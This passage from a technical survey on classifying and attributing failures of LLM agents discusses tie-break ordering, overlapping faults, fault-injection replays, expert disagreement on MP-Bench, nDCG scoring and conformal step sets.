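The prompts differed in four ways. The original definition covered a part of the problem that the model "noticed or invented", while the human version covered only noticing. The original asked the judge to search every solution for each kind of failure, which may encourage it to find something. People instead answered one yes-or-no question about solutions they had already marked wrong. People received a worked example, and the judge had explicit instructions to grade against the reference answer. The experiment changed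 all four at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. The shared example may have led both people and the model to the same narrow reading of the category. The agreement therefore holds for this definition with this example, and another example might produce different labels.

Some of the judge's extra Collapse labels came from faulty test questions. In one pair of problems, the Bengali and Chinese translations left out that a group of puppies had spots. The reference answer was 89%, but the translated text supported 11%, so models that solved the translated problem correctly were marked wrong. The judge labeled 27 of the 32 affected solutions as Collapse, while the two groups of speakers gave that label to 4 and 8. Over the whole sample, the judge found Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of speakers. Without the round containing these problems, the ratio fell to 1.17, but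 kappa rose only to 0.180. The translation errors therefore explain much of the difference in totals, but most of the disagreement about individual solutions remains.

The range from 26.4% to 76.4% depends on evidence that people mostly did not reproduce. When the judge used the narrower human definition, it found Collapse less often, so fewer failures might have had evidence for both categories. Beesetty did not repeat the ordering test with the new prompt.

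### Four checks before comparing failure rates

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure categories across models:

- Reverse the order of the tests. If the most common category changes, report the share of failures with any evidence for each category. This needs only one more pass over the stored verdicts.
- Report how many failures have evidence for several categories. If the classifier stores its evidence separately, this costs nothing.
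- Have people label a sample that includes the hard cases. An early sample covering six of the languages suggested no bias in the judge, because the first languages to come back were those in which the models did best.
- If the judge uses a category much more or less often than people do, read the items responsible before reporting a bias. This is how the missing puppy clause came to light.

The first two checks require a classifier that keeps E(τ), so a team whose prompt returns only one category per run would have to reclassify its runs.

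### Whether the result applies to agents

The study's evidence is narrow. The test problems come from eight structures, with the numbers and languages varied. One author defined the taxonomy, built the classifier and served as the first reviewer for Telugu. Each language had one reviewer per round, so an apparent difference between languages could come from a strict reviewer or from models failing differently. Beesetty therefore treats the effect on other taxonomies as a hypothesis. Disagreement over individual solutions doesn't prove that a ranking of models by failure rate would change, since two raters can choose different solutions and still reach similar totals.

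No one seems to have run a comparable ordering test on agent trajectories. It would be simple to do with a classifier like the one Wang, Shi and colleagues use for AppWorld, by having the script continue after the first match and store every category that applies. The result is hard to predict. Long agent runs often contain several errors, so they offer more opportunities for overlap than short mathematics solutions do. But much of the overlap in the mathematics study may come from two similar definitions, which a better list of categories could avoid.

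Changing the order of the tests can have a large effect even when the original order is justified. In ALFWorld, an agent that never finds a mug can't pick it up, heat it or put it away, so it makes sense to test these milestones in that order. Testing them in reverse would move nearly every failure to "not placed" and make the table less informative. There is no such reason to test for interface errors before missing items, since an agent can easily make both mistakes independently.

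The closest evidence from agent tasks comes from varying the wording of the prompt rather than the order of the categories. Mazaheri and Mazaheri asked eight models to diagnose 400 short synthetic agent traces, first with a menu of nine labels and then in their own words. A script, with help from another model, matched the free descriptions to the same nine labels. Without the menu, agreement with the intended labels fell by 14 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of the drop may come from the matching, which nobody has validated, and a model wrote both the traces and their labels. Still, the size of the drop across all eight models suggests that the categories assigned to agent failures also depend on how the question is asked.

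### Reasons to keep a single label

A table with one label per failure is easy to read because its shares add up to 100%. In the ScienceWorld results of Wang, Shi and colleagues, a single run can count as a format error, a procedural error and a fatal action, so the sum of the shares is not meaningful.

A single label also gives each failure one owner. If the skipped-check run goes only to the people responsible for the research agent, they know they have to deal with it, but if it also goes to the people who maintain the checker, each group may wait for the other. Single labels also make agreement between raters easier to measure. Standard kappa compares one label from each rater, so when one rater marks a wrong price and another marks both a wrong price and a skipped check, someone has to decide how much credit to give the partial match.

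Sometimes a program needs a single failure category to decide what to do next. *DiagEval* uses the category to divide its follow-up attempts among three kinds of exploration. The same kind had succeeded most often for wrong strategy, wrong target and environment boundary, so confusing these categories would make little difference to where most of the attempts should go. A poor tie-break rule does the most harm when the competing categories lead to different repairs.

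Counting every defect can also distort the totals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a run in which an agent makes a wrong plan, edits the wrong module, runs a test from the wrong directory and misreads the result. All four defects are visible, but the wrong plan led to the other three. Counting all four would give extra weight to long runs and to agents that keep working after they have lost any real chance of success.

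As a compromise, Jarmak attaches as many descriptive tags as are useful, then picks one "first upstream" failure, the earliest one that materially reduced the run's chance of success. Only this failure is counted in the frequency table, while the tags preserve the other information. To test a candidate, the reviewer asks whether the later failure could still have happened in the same way if that step had been correct and everything before it were unchanged. If it could not, the step is a plausible cause. Otherwise, the step may be only a symptom, or the trajectory may not contain enough information to decide, in which case the reviewer leaves the cause unresolved. Jarmak acknowledges that the evidence for this procedure is one observational study and one practitioner's method, with no controlled test of whether it improves an agent.

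In the skipped-check run, the scheme would count the price error and keep "skipped check" as a tag, so a later search for checker problems would still find the run. The wrong-date run is harder because the result depends on what "the later failure" means. If it means the €620 charge, correcting the price would have prevented it, so the price error counts as the first upstream failure and the wrong date becomes a tag. If it means the failure of the whole task, neither correction alone would have prevented it. Reviewers who use this check therefore need to agree beforehand whether they are explaining a particular defect in the result or the failure of the entire run.

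## What single labels do to failure counts and repair priorities

Teams use tables of failure categories to decide what to repair first. When runs contain several faults, repairing the largest category can yield much less than repairing a smaller one, although teams usually expect it to yield the most. An invented example with round numbers shows how this can happen.

### One hundred failed runs

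An agent answers questions using a web search and a document reader. Fault A is a search that returns nothing useful, and fault B is a document that the reader fails to open. Of 100 failed runs, 30 contain only fault A, 20 contain only fault B, and 50 contain both. A single-label classifier that tests for A first reports 80 failures from A and 20 from B. If it tests for B first, it reports 30 from A and 70 from B.

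Neither table shows how many runs a repair would rescue, because that depends on what the questions in the 50 shared runs required. If each question needed one fact from the web and another from a document, either fault was enough to spoil the answer. These failures are then overdetermined, and repairing the search rescues only the 30 runs where nothing else went wrong. If the web and the document each contained the whole answer, the agent failed only because both tools failed. The failures are then conjunctive, and repairing the search rescues 80 runs. The shared runs could also be error chains, for instance if the failed search left the agent with the wrong file name to open.

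| Structure of the 50 shared runs | Rescued by repairing A | Rescued by repairing B | Rescued by repairing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermined | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Conjunctive | 80 | 70 | 100 |
| Error chain, A produced B | 80 | 20 to 70 | 100 |
| Error chain, B produced A | 30 to 80 | 70 | 100 |

These figures assume that each repair removes its fault completely and causes no new ones. If a share q of the 50 runs is conjunctive and the rest are overdetermined, repairing A rescues 30 + 50q runs and repairing B rescues 20 + 50q.

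A multi-label table counts every fault in every run, so it shows A in 80 runs and B in 70 regardless of how the faults combine to cause failures. These counts correctly predict how many runs each repair would rescue only if the shared runs are conjunctive, meaning that both faults were needed for the failure. If the shared runs are overdetermined, meaning that either fault was enough, repairing A alone will rescue 30 runs instead of 80.

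The counts still show that repairing A rescues at least the 30 runs that contain only A and at most the 80 that contain A at all. Reversing the order of the tests, as Beesetty did, produces the same two numbers, so it gives a rough idea of how uncertain the value of a repair is.

The value of a repair also depends on what the team has already repaired. In the overdetermined case, repairing B alone rescues 20 runs, but repairing it after A rescues 70. A team that measured each repair separately and added the results would expect the two together to rescue 50 runs, but they would rescue 100. In the conjunctive case, the same addition would give 150 rescued runs when only 100 failed.

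### How often problems occur together

*IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 80 programming tasks. It checked the roughly 3,170 failed runs against twelve automatic rules, and a run could match several. The most common pair was "thrashing" and "context loss", which occurred together in 599 failed runs (18.9%).

Thrashing occurred in 894 failed runs and context loss in 875. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in about 894 × 875 / 3,170 ≈ 247 runs, but the actual overlap is more than twice that. This doesn't make them joint causes, because the same behaviour can match both rules. The thrashing rule matches more than four edits to the same file, and the context-loss rule matches more than five rereadings of the same file. An agent that edits one file six times and rereads it after each edit matches both. Rereading after an edit is common,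 and the agents' next action after an edit was to read a file 55.9% of the time. Longer runs are also more likely to match both rules, whatever made them fail.

Premature editing, which means changing code after reading fewer than three files, occurred with thrashing in 584 runs. Mateega and colleagues take this as a sign that hasty edits often lead to unstable ones later. But premature editing was so common (1,998 runs) that about 563 runs would have both failures by chance. Premature editing and context loss occurred together in 435 runs, fewer than the 551 expected by chance. These totals combine all fifteen models, and the weaker ones account for most of the premature editing, so there could still be a link within individual models.

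Some labelled behaviours are also common in successful traces. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that agents using Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of successful traces and 59% of failed ones. A team that classified only the failed traces would see repetition in more than half of them and might spend weeks suppressing it for no gain.

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers check 500 failed runs, 125 from each of four benchmarks, for five kinds of problem. The reviewers could mark several in one run.

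| Problem | Runs | Agent later recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ended the task with a known issue unresolved | 160 | 0 |
| Tried repeatedly to repair something and failed | 119 | 11 |
| Corrected one thing but left another necessary condition unmet | 113 | 10 |
| Misused a tool repeatedly | 23 | 16 |
| Ignored corrective feedback | 13 | 3 |

They found at least one of these problems in 224 runs and only other kinds of problem in 129. They lacked the evidence to judge the cause in the remaining 147, so those runs can't show how many causes a failure had. The 224 runs received 428 labels in total, so a classifier that kept one label per run would have discarded 204, nearly half.

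The first three problems in the table occurred together in 78 runs. They may often form a single sequence, in which an agent fixes one thing, fails several times to fix another and then gives up. The reviewers did not test what would have happened if any one of these problems had been absent. They recorded whether the agent recovered from each problem, and Huang and colleagues did not treat a recovered problem as the cause of the failure. This makes a large difference for tool misuse, from which the agent recovered in 16 of 23 runs. A reader who saw only the labels would conclude that better tool use could rescue up to 23 runs, but the misuse clearly remained unresolved in only 5 of them.

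The overlap can be even larger when agents work in groups. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), 78.6% of 3,211 failed runs had both a recovery failure and a consensus failure. But a group that agrees too early on a wrong answer has usually also failed to correct it, so in many of these runs the two labels may describe a single event.

### Injecting two faults at once

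A more direct way to study combined faults is to put them into runs that would otherwise succeed. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) did this with an agent that repairs software problems from GitHub. They took recordings of 297 successful runs and replayed each one unchanged to confirm that it still succeeded. They then altered a step, for example by corrupting the arguments of a tool call or deleting an important edit, and replayed the run in a fresh copy of the project. The project's own tests showed whether the result was still correct.

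Single faults turned success into failure in 35.7% of 3,868 injections. The rate ranged from 0.4% for cutting off part of the context to 99.2% for duplicating a retry loop. The researchers also injected three pairs of faults together. Runs failed in 81.0% of these 780 paired injections, more often than with either fault alone.

It is tempting to conclude that faults make each other worse, but two faults will usually do more damage than one even if they don't interact. If the first causes failure with probability p₁, the second with probability p₂, and they act independently, then

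probability of failure with both = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If two independent faults each caused failure at the overall rate of 35.7%, together they would cause it 58.7% of the time, well below 81.0%. That comparison is fair only if the paired faults were typical of all fifteen kinds tested. Two independent faults that each cause failure 56.4% of the time would produce the 81.0% rate. Several kinds of fault could plausibly be that harmful, since faults in tool calls, logic and edits averaged between 44% and 50%. The combined rate could therefore arise whether or not the faults reinforce each other.

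The 81.0% figure also doesn't show what proportion of failures are conjunctive or overdetermined. Measuring that requires injecting each fault alone and then both together into the same run. If two independent faults each caused failure in 56.4% of runs, both would be sufficient on their own in 31.8% of runs and exactly one would be in 49.2%. Those add up to 81.0% without any failure that needs the combination, so the figure could include many overdetermined failures and no conjunctive ones.

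### Repairs that seem to fail

Suppose that the 50 shared runs in the first example are overdetermined, and that the classifier tests for fault A first. It labels 80 runs A and 20 runs B, so the team repairs the search. Thirty runs now succeed, and the classifier labels the 70 that still fail B. The number of failures attributed to the document reader has risen from 20 to 70, although the reader hasn't changed. A developer could easily conclude that the search repair did little good and also broke the reader, and undo a repair that all 50 shared runs need.

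If the shared runs are conjunctive, the same repair leaves 20 failures and the count for B doesn't change. If one category rises suddenly after another is repaired, some of its failures may therefore have been counted under the repaired category. The developer can check by looking for fault B in the old trajectories.

Ordered tests can also hide a large share of the problems in a real table. *Incident-Arena* (2026) evaluates agents that repair faults planted in other software systems. In 809 failed runs, a planted fault or its damage remained at the end, but only 170 of those runs failed the test for this first. A table of first failures would omit this problem from the other 639 runs, almost four-fifths. The tests check the state in which the agent left the system, so the 639 are hidden defects in the outcome and not necessarily hidden causes in the agent's reasoning.

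The replay study in *VERSE* also tested correcting only the step that an analyser blames. An LLM diagnosed 298 failed runs and proposed a small correction for each, which counted as a success only if the run then passed twice. Correcting one step fixed 50.3% of the runs. Allowing up to five corrections raised this to 67.1%, with an average of 1.65 corrections.

The additional corrections rescued about 50 runs. Some of these runs probably contained two faults that both needed correcting, like the wrong-date run in the travel-booking example. In others, the first correction may have missed the only fault. That is a serious possibility, because when Wang, Ge and colleagues injected a single known fault, the same kind of LLM diagnosis identified the exact step only 36.9% of the time. Telling these cases apart would require removing each correction in turn and checking whether the run still succeeds,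 which is the idea behind minimal repair sets.

Even an accurate diagnosis does not guarantee a repair. *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (2025) reports a repair rate of 66.8% when the repair method received both the location and the root cause. Some of the remaining failures may have had a second cause, and others may have been repaired poorly. Both problems also occur in ordinary software repair. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) examines 48 runs in which a programming agent failed when given a detailed diagnosis of the bug, although it had succeeded without one. In 15 of them, the agent fixed only part of the problem, such as one of two affected methods, and in 13 it produced no patch.

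The opposite error is to credit a repair with a success it did not cause. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) applied three repair methods to 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems. The methods that gave agents feedback on the failure did no better than plain reruns with the same budget, so most of the rescued runs seem to have succeeded because they got another try. One plain rerun produced the accepted answer, 30%, with a note that it was based on general historical patterns, not the evidence the task required. A developer who had changed something before that rerun would probably have thought the change worked.

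### Misleading comparisons between models

Overlapping faults can also make two models look different when they have a fault equally often. Suppose models X and Y each attempt 200 tasks. X fails 40 times, always with fault A alone. Y fails 60 times, with only A in 10 runs, both A and B in 30, and only B in 20. A classifier that assigns one label per failure and tests for B first will report A in 40 of X's failures but only 10 of Y's, although A occurred in 40 runs of each model.

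This matters most when one model's failures overlap much more than another's, as they did in Beesetty's ordering experiment. *WorldBench* (2026) assigns each failed run to one of five categories, including wrong output, unwanted edits and reaching the step limit, and compares models by the share of failures in each. Wrong output is the largest category for the stronger models, while the step limit accounts for up to 43% of failures in the weakest. That difference may well be real, since the weaker models do take more steps. But an agent can make an unwanted edit and then run out of steps, and the table counts only one of the two, so it can't show whether weak models make fewer unwanted edits or whether the runs containing them are counted in another category.

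Allowing several labels per run does not help if the reported figures are shares of all labels. *UniACE* (2026) lets its classifier assign several categories to a run, then divides each category's count by the total number of labels. In the example, fault A would make up 100% of X's labels and 44% of Y's, which again hides that both models have it in 40 runs. *UniACE* states that its percentages are not shares of failed runs, but a reader who sees only the chart could miss this.

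A failure label's share of failed runs can mislead when comparing models, even if it is correct, because stronger models fail less often. In *IDE-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the context-loss rule in 74.6% of its failed runs, compared with about 64% for Grok 4.1 Fast. But Sonnet failed much less often, so out of 400 attempts each, about 50 failed Sonnet runs matched the rule, compared with 152 for Grok. The share is useful for improving Sonnet, but choosing between the models requires the number of matching runs per attempt.

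### Overlapping faults in Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning when a user resumed an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had acted and repeated itself |
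| New limits on the length of its messages | 16 to 20 April | Lower coding quality |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. It restored the higher reasoning effort on 7 April, but the clearing bug remained for three more days. Anyone who expected a single cause could have concluded from the continuing complaints that the lower reasoning effort had not caused the decline.

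The clearing bug also produced two kinds of complaint. Users found the agent forgetful, and Anthropic believes the bug made them reach their usage limits sooner because the system could no longer reuse stored input. A table sorted by symptom would have counted this one cause under two headings. Two unrelated experiments at Anthropic made the bug harder to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm it.

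Anthropic does not report how many sessions were affected by two of the changes at once. The incident therefore clearly shows that a set of failures can have several causes, but it is weaker evidence that a single run can. The closest example of a conjunctive failure is the drop in coding quality caused by the length limit in combination with other changes to the agent's instructions. Engineers found the limit's effect by removing lines from the instructions and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

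An earlier incident at the company is a better example of one fault hiding another, though it involved the servers that run the models, not an agent's decisions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a workaround that engineers added in December 2024 because the system sometimes dropped the most probable next token. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate bug in the method for finding the most probable tokens. That bug then began to affect users.

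The same postmortem describes two changes that did much more harm together. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Complaints rose sharply the same day, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change.

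## When experts or models name different steps

Failure counts and repair plans depend on someone's judgement of what went wrong in each run, and careful readers often judge the same run differently. In the skipped-check run of the travel-booking example, one expert might name the wrong price and another the skipped check. Both would be right, and each would probably accept the other's answer. But experts can also differ because one overlooked something, they disagree about how the agent should have worked, or the record is unclear. A list of the steps they named isn't enough to tell why they differed.

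### Three experts, 289 runs

Most benchmarks record a single answer for each run, which hides any disagreements between annotators. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* keeps them in its benchmark, MP-Bench, which contains 169 runs of Magentic-One, averaging 33 steps, and 120 runs of CaptainAgent, averaging 8. Three experts with at least five years' experience in AI independently judged every step of every run. When they thought a step was wrong, they explained why and described what the agent should have done. The work took 346 hours.

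MP-Bench ranks the flagged steps in each run by consensus rate, the share of experts who flagged the step, so that developers can start with the ones everyone noticed. Only 16.2% of the flagged steps were flagged by all three experts, while 27.8% were flagged by two and 56.1% by just one.

Pairs of experts agreed more often than these figures suggest. When one expert flagged a step, a given colleague had also flagged it about 48% of the time. The percentages also exclude steps that none of the three experts flagged, so they can't be converted into a kappa.

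In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The first would see a mistake as soon as the agents began to write code, and the second would look for one later. Rereading the trajectory won't settle this, because the analysts disagree about what a good plan would have been. Both may still have found a cause. If searching first would have rescued the run, and so would writing better code, the failure is conjunctive.

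### Scoring a ranking of steps

To test a model on MP-Bench, the researchers give it the whole trajectory and have it list every error. They do this three times, rank the steps by how many of the three answers include them, and compare this ranking with the experts' ranking.

The comparison uses normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure from research on search engines that gives more credit for important items near the top of a list. In its usual form,

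DCG = g₁/log₂2 + g₂/log₂3 + g₃/log₂4 + …

nDCG = DCG of the model's ranking / DCG of the experts' ranking

Here gᵢ is the value of the step that the model put in position i. With linear gain, gᵢ is n, the number of experts who flagged the step. With exponential gain, it is 2ⁿ − 1, which gives more weight to steps that many experts flagged. A step that nobody flagged is worth 0.

Suppose three experts flagged step A, two flagged B and one flagged C. With linear gain, the experts' ranking has a DCG of 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.76. A model that returns the steps in reverse order gets 1/1 + 2/1.585 + 3/2 = 3.76, so its nDCG is 3.76/4.76 = 0.79.

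| Model's answer | nDCG, linear gain | nDCG, exponential gain |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C, B, A | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| A step nobody flagged, then A, B, C | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Only A | 0.63 | 0.75 |

A model can therefore score well even if it completely reverses the ranking, or names one step and misses two others. An nDCG of 0.75 doesn't mean that three-quarters of the answers are correct, and it can't be compared directly with step accuracy.

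The next table gives some of the results with exponential gain, counting the first five positions. In the last two rows, three models answered once each, so the number of answers is the same as for a single model.

| Analyser | Magentic-One runs | CaptainAgent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
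| GPT-4.1, GPT-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.82 |

Nearly all the models clearly beat the random ranking. The exception is o3-mini, which scores slightly below random on the CaptainAgent runs with linear gain (0.41 against 0.42).

Mixing model families helps on the long runs, where ten answers from Sonnet alone scored only 0.48, lower than one answer from each of three models. The gain on the CaptainAgent runs may be mostly noise, since the paper reports both 0.79 and 0.77 for three answers from Sonnet.

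The researchers liken the variation across a model's repeated answers to the experts' different perspectives, but this variation adds little to the scores. At a sampling temperature of zero, which makes repeated answers nearly identical, four of the five models lost 0.02 or less from their scores at the usual setting, while the small Qwen model lost much more. A single answer can list several steps, so a model doesn't need to vary its answers to name more than one.

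### Did single labels cause the low scores on earlier benchmarks?

The MP-Bench paper concludes that models looked bad at attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer, not because the models lacked the ability. Its experiment can't establish this, because MP-Bench differs from Who&When in its runs, labels, prompt and metric, and most of the models tested were newer. Any of these differences could have improved the results.

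Other experiments raised scores while keeping the single label. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o named a nonexistent step number in 20.6% of the CaptainAgent runs in Who&When and 13.8% of the Magentic-One runs. Numbering the steps in the prompt raised its step accuracy from 15% to 40% on the CaptainAgent runs, where random choice gets 19%, and from 6% to 21% on the Magentic-One runs. So at least some of the near-random results came from the model miscounting steps. *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, which also uses single labels, raised step accuracy from 17% to 30% by giving the analyser the agents' inputs and a description of the system as well as the agents' outputs.

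Some results on single labels are also well above random. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), GPT-4o finds the labelled step in 17.2% of the Magentic-One runs in Who&When, about four times the random rate. Sonnet's score of 0.44 on MP-Bench is 3.4 times the random score. These ratios come from different metrics, so they don't show which result is better, but they don't suggest that models do much better when several answers count.

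The best support for the paper's claim also comes from Ma and colleagues. They reviewed 29 Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. GPT-4o found the labelled step in 24% of the uncertain runs and 44% of the other 15, while GPT-5 found it in 7% and 53%. GPT-5 therefore scored about 31% overall. If it had done as well on the uncertain runs as on the clear ones, it would have scored 53%, so doubtful labels could account for about a third of its errors. It still missed the labelled step in nearly half of the clear runs.

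Even that third doesn't come only from runs with several causes. Nine of the 14 uncertain runs contained several attempts at the task, each of which could have its own decisive error. In five, it was unclear which agent was responsible, and in seven, Ma and colleagues saw no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems. Listing several correct steps in the answer key would help with runs that have several causes, but wrong labels would still need to be corrected.

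A direct comparison would use the same runs, models and prompt, and change only the answer key. For example, the MP-Bench experts could meet and agree on one decisive step for each run. Researchers could then check each model's top-ranked step against that label, and again against all the steps the experts had flagged. Random choice would also do better in the second check because more steps count as correct, so each check would need its own random baseline. If the models beat random choice by much more in the second check, the single-answer assumption would explain a good part of their poor results.

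The comparison also needs a human score. Researchers could compute one from MP-Bench's existing data by scoring each expert's list against a ranking made from the other two, but the paper does not report this. Sonnet's 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs would be close to human performance if experts scored 0.5, but far below it if they scored 0.9.

### Steps that only one expert flagged

The paper treats a step flagged by one expert as a failure from that expert's perspective. Some of these steps probably are, but the instructions make other explanations likely. The experts had to mark every incorrect action, including repetitions of the same error, without deciding whether it caused the failure. The instructions even allow for runs that ended with a correct answer. An expert may therefore correctly flag an error that did not cause any failure.

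Experts also miss errors. They spent about 31 minutes on each Magentic-One run, less than a minute per step. Missed errors alone could produce almost exactly the split in MP-Bench. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the three experts agree completely on what counts as an error. One error in eight is obvious, and each expert notices it 90% of the time. The rest are subtle, and each expert notices them 30% of the time. Of the errors that anyone flagged, all three experts would then have flagged 16%, two 28% and one 56%. The percentages alone are therefore not evidence that the experts had different perspectives, though this example doesn't show that missed errors caused the split.

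Showing each expert the steps that only a colleague flagged, along with the colleague's reasons, would be a simple way to tell oversights from disagreements. An expert who then accepts a step had probably overlooked it, while one who still rejects it has a different view of the run or thinks the colleague made a mistake.

*Repair or Resample?* comes close to such a check. For each of 536 failed runs, three annotators independently chose one or more of four failure categories, a primary category, and the earliest step that showed an error connected to the failure. A fourth annotator then read the full trajectory and all three sets of labels, and could overrule the other three.

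With an explicit rule for choosing one step, all three annotators picked the same step in 73.88% of the runs, and at least two did in 95.90%. They agreed less often on complete annotations, which had to match on every category as well as the step. In 214 runs, two annotators' complete annotations matched and the third's differed. A fourth annotator sided with the two in 124 of these runs and with the third in 48, and wrote a new annotation in the other 42. The lone annotation was usually not adopted, but it was chosen too often to dismiss as noise.

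The fourth annotator also changed 23 of the 210 annotations on which the first three had agreed. Over the whole set, the final categories differed from the pooled initial categories in 113 runs, or 21.08%. The fourth annotator added 123 category labels that nobody had proposed and removed 69 that at least one of the three had assigned, including 16 that all three had assigned. The fourth annotator could also be wrong, and nobody independently checked the final annotations.

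The three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.62 for the primary category. This figure calls for some caution because it doesn't fit well with the others. Any two annotators agreed on 89.86% of the primary categories, which gives a kappa of 0.62 only if they would have agreed about 73% of the time by chance. For that to happen, one category must have received at least 84% of the initial primary labels. The largest primary category has only 38% of the final labels, even though the fourth annotator adopted one of the three complete annotations unchanged in 436 runs.

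Some disagreement comes from unclear definitions. The category for repeated or stalled progress had a kappa of only 0.37 and accounted for 86 of the 123 added labels, even though the annotators had a rule for distinguishing justified retries from pointless ones. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which concerns language model failures rather than agent failures, two annotators initially agreed on 71.4% of 21 cases from one dataset. After they discussed the definitions, their agreement over the study rose to 88.2%.

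Annotators can record several causes without recording their disagreements. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), they mark every step that contributed to a failure and discuss ambiguous runs until they agree. When several judges each name one step and a vote decides, only one cause is recorded. For *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each chose a root-cause step for 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs, and two agreed on 346. The other 384 went to manual review, and each run ended up with a single label. In the skipped-check run, such a vote could discard a real cause.

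Other datasets can't show whether labelers disagree. *SearchAuditor* (2026) gives each failure one critical step and a tolerance span around it, but only one person labels each run.

### Sets that contain the labelled step

An analyser can also return several steps because it is unsure which one is correct. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, use conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces one uncertain answer with a set that contains the correct answer at a chosen rate. Their methods return consecutive steps, which are easier to inspect than steps scattered over the run. The version that does best on Who&When works like this:

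1. Collect n failed runs in which annotators have labelled the decisive step. An LLM gives every step in these runs a score for how likely it is to contain the critical error.
2. In each run, add the scores from the first step up to and including the labelled one, and divide by the length of the run.
3. Sort the n results from smallest to largest. The one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, becomes the threshold, where α is the share of misses the developer will accept.
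4. In a new run, add up the scores from the start in the same way and keep every step until the total would exceed the threshold.

The labelled step of the new run then falls in the returned set with a probability that satisfies

1 − α ≤ P(labelled step is in the set) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 99 calibration runs and α = 0.2, the threshold is the 80th smallest result, and the set contains the labelled step between 80% and 81% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the LLM's scores are poor, though poor scores can make the sets larger.

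The guarantee assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every ordering of all the runs is equally likely. The new run's result is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has an 80% chance of being within the threshold. Changing the agent or its tasks after calibration may break this assumption. The 80% rate is an average over runs, so the sets could contain the label in nearly all short runs but miss it much more often in long ones.

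On Who&When, the sets are too large to help much. With a target of 80%, the best method removed 31% of the steps on average, which would leave about 21 steps to inspect in a run of 30. Another method removed up to 80% of the steps on artificial mathematics runs, but most errors in those runs were near the start, and the method used an LLM trained to score the steps. Who&When has too few runs to train an LLM this way. The simplest scorer barely beat guessing on the mathematics runs but did as well as a more elaborate one on Who&When, so the sets there may be shortened mainly because the labelled steps tend to come early.

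Feng and colleagues assume one decisive error per run, so a set of 21 steps reflects uncertainty about where that error is and does not mean that the run had more than one cause. If the developer raises the target from 80% to 95%, the set will usually grow, even though the failure is the same.

The set can also leave out a real cause and still count as correct. Suppose the price error in the skipped-check run is at step 3, the skipped check is at step 9, and the annotator labelled step 3. A set containing steps 1 to 5 includes the labelled step, so it counts as correct, but a developer who reads only those steps will miss the skipped check. In the wrong-date run, a set could likewise include the labelled step but leave out the other fault that needs correcting.

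Feng and colleagues suggest extending the guarantee to cover all the errors in a run. They used single labels because they had no dataset with more detailed ones. MP-Bench is closer to what they would need, but its experts marked incorrect steps rather than causes. Someone would also have to decide whether the set must include steps that only one expert flagged.

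## Giving a failure every label that applies

Multi-label classification returns a set of labels, each naming a separate fault. Conformal prediction also returns a set, but it contains steps that might be the one decisive error. For the skipped-check run in the travel-booking example, a multi-label analyser can report both the wrong price and the skipped check, so it needs no tie-break rule.

### The answer as a set of pairs

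Li, Bei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning*, define the task formally. Let A be the set of agents in the system and E the list of error types. A label is a pair (a, e), meaning that agent a made an error of type e. Given a failed run, the analyser predicts a set

Y ⊆ A × E

that contains every pair that contributed to the failure.

Suppose the travel-booking system has four error types: wrong value, wrong tool, skipped verification and ignored instruction. With three agents, there are 12 possible (agent, error type) pairs and 2¹² = 4,096 possible sets of pairs. The correct set for the skipped-check run is {(research agent, wrong value), (checker, skipped verification)}. For the wrong-date run, it is {(research agent, wrong value), (booking agent, wrong value)}. Each set lists a pair only once, so the second set would stay the same if the booking agent had also misspelled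 the customer's name.

AFANet, the classifier that Li and colleagues built, is more limited than their definition. It can report several faulty agents, but it gives each agent at most one error type, which leaves 5³ = 125 possible answers for the travel-booking system. If one agent makes two kinds of error, AFANet keeps the type with the higher score and drops the other.

### Scoring a set of labels

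An analyser's answer Ŷ can miss labels that belong in Y, add labels that don't, or both. Researchers use four common measures:

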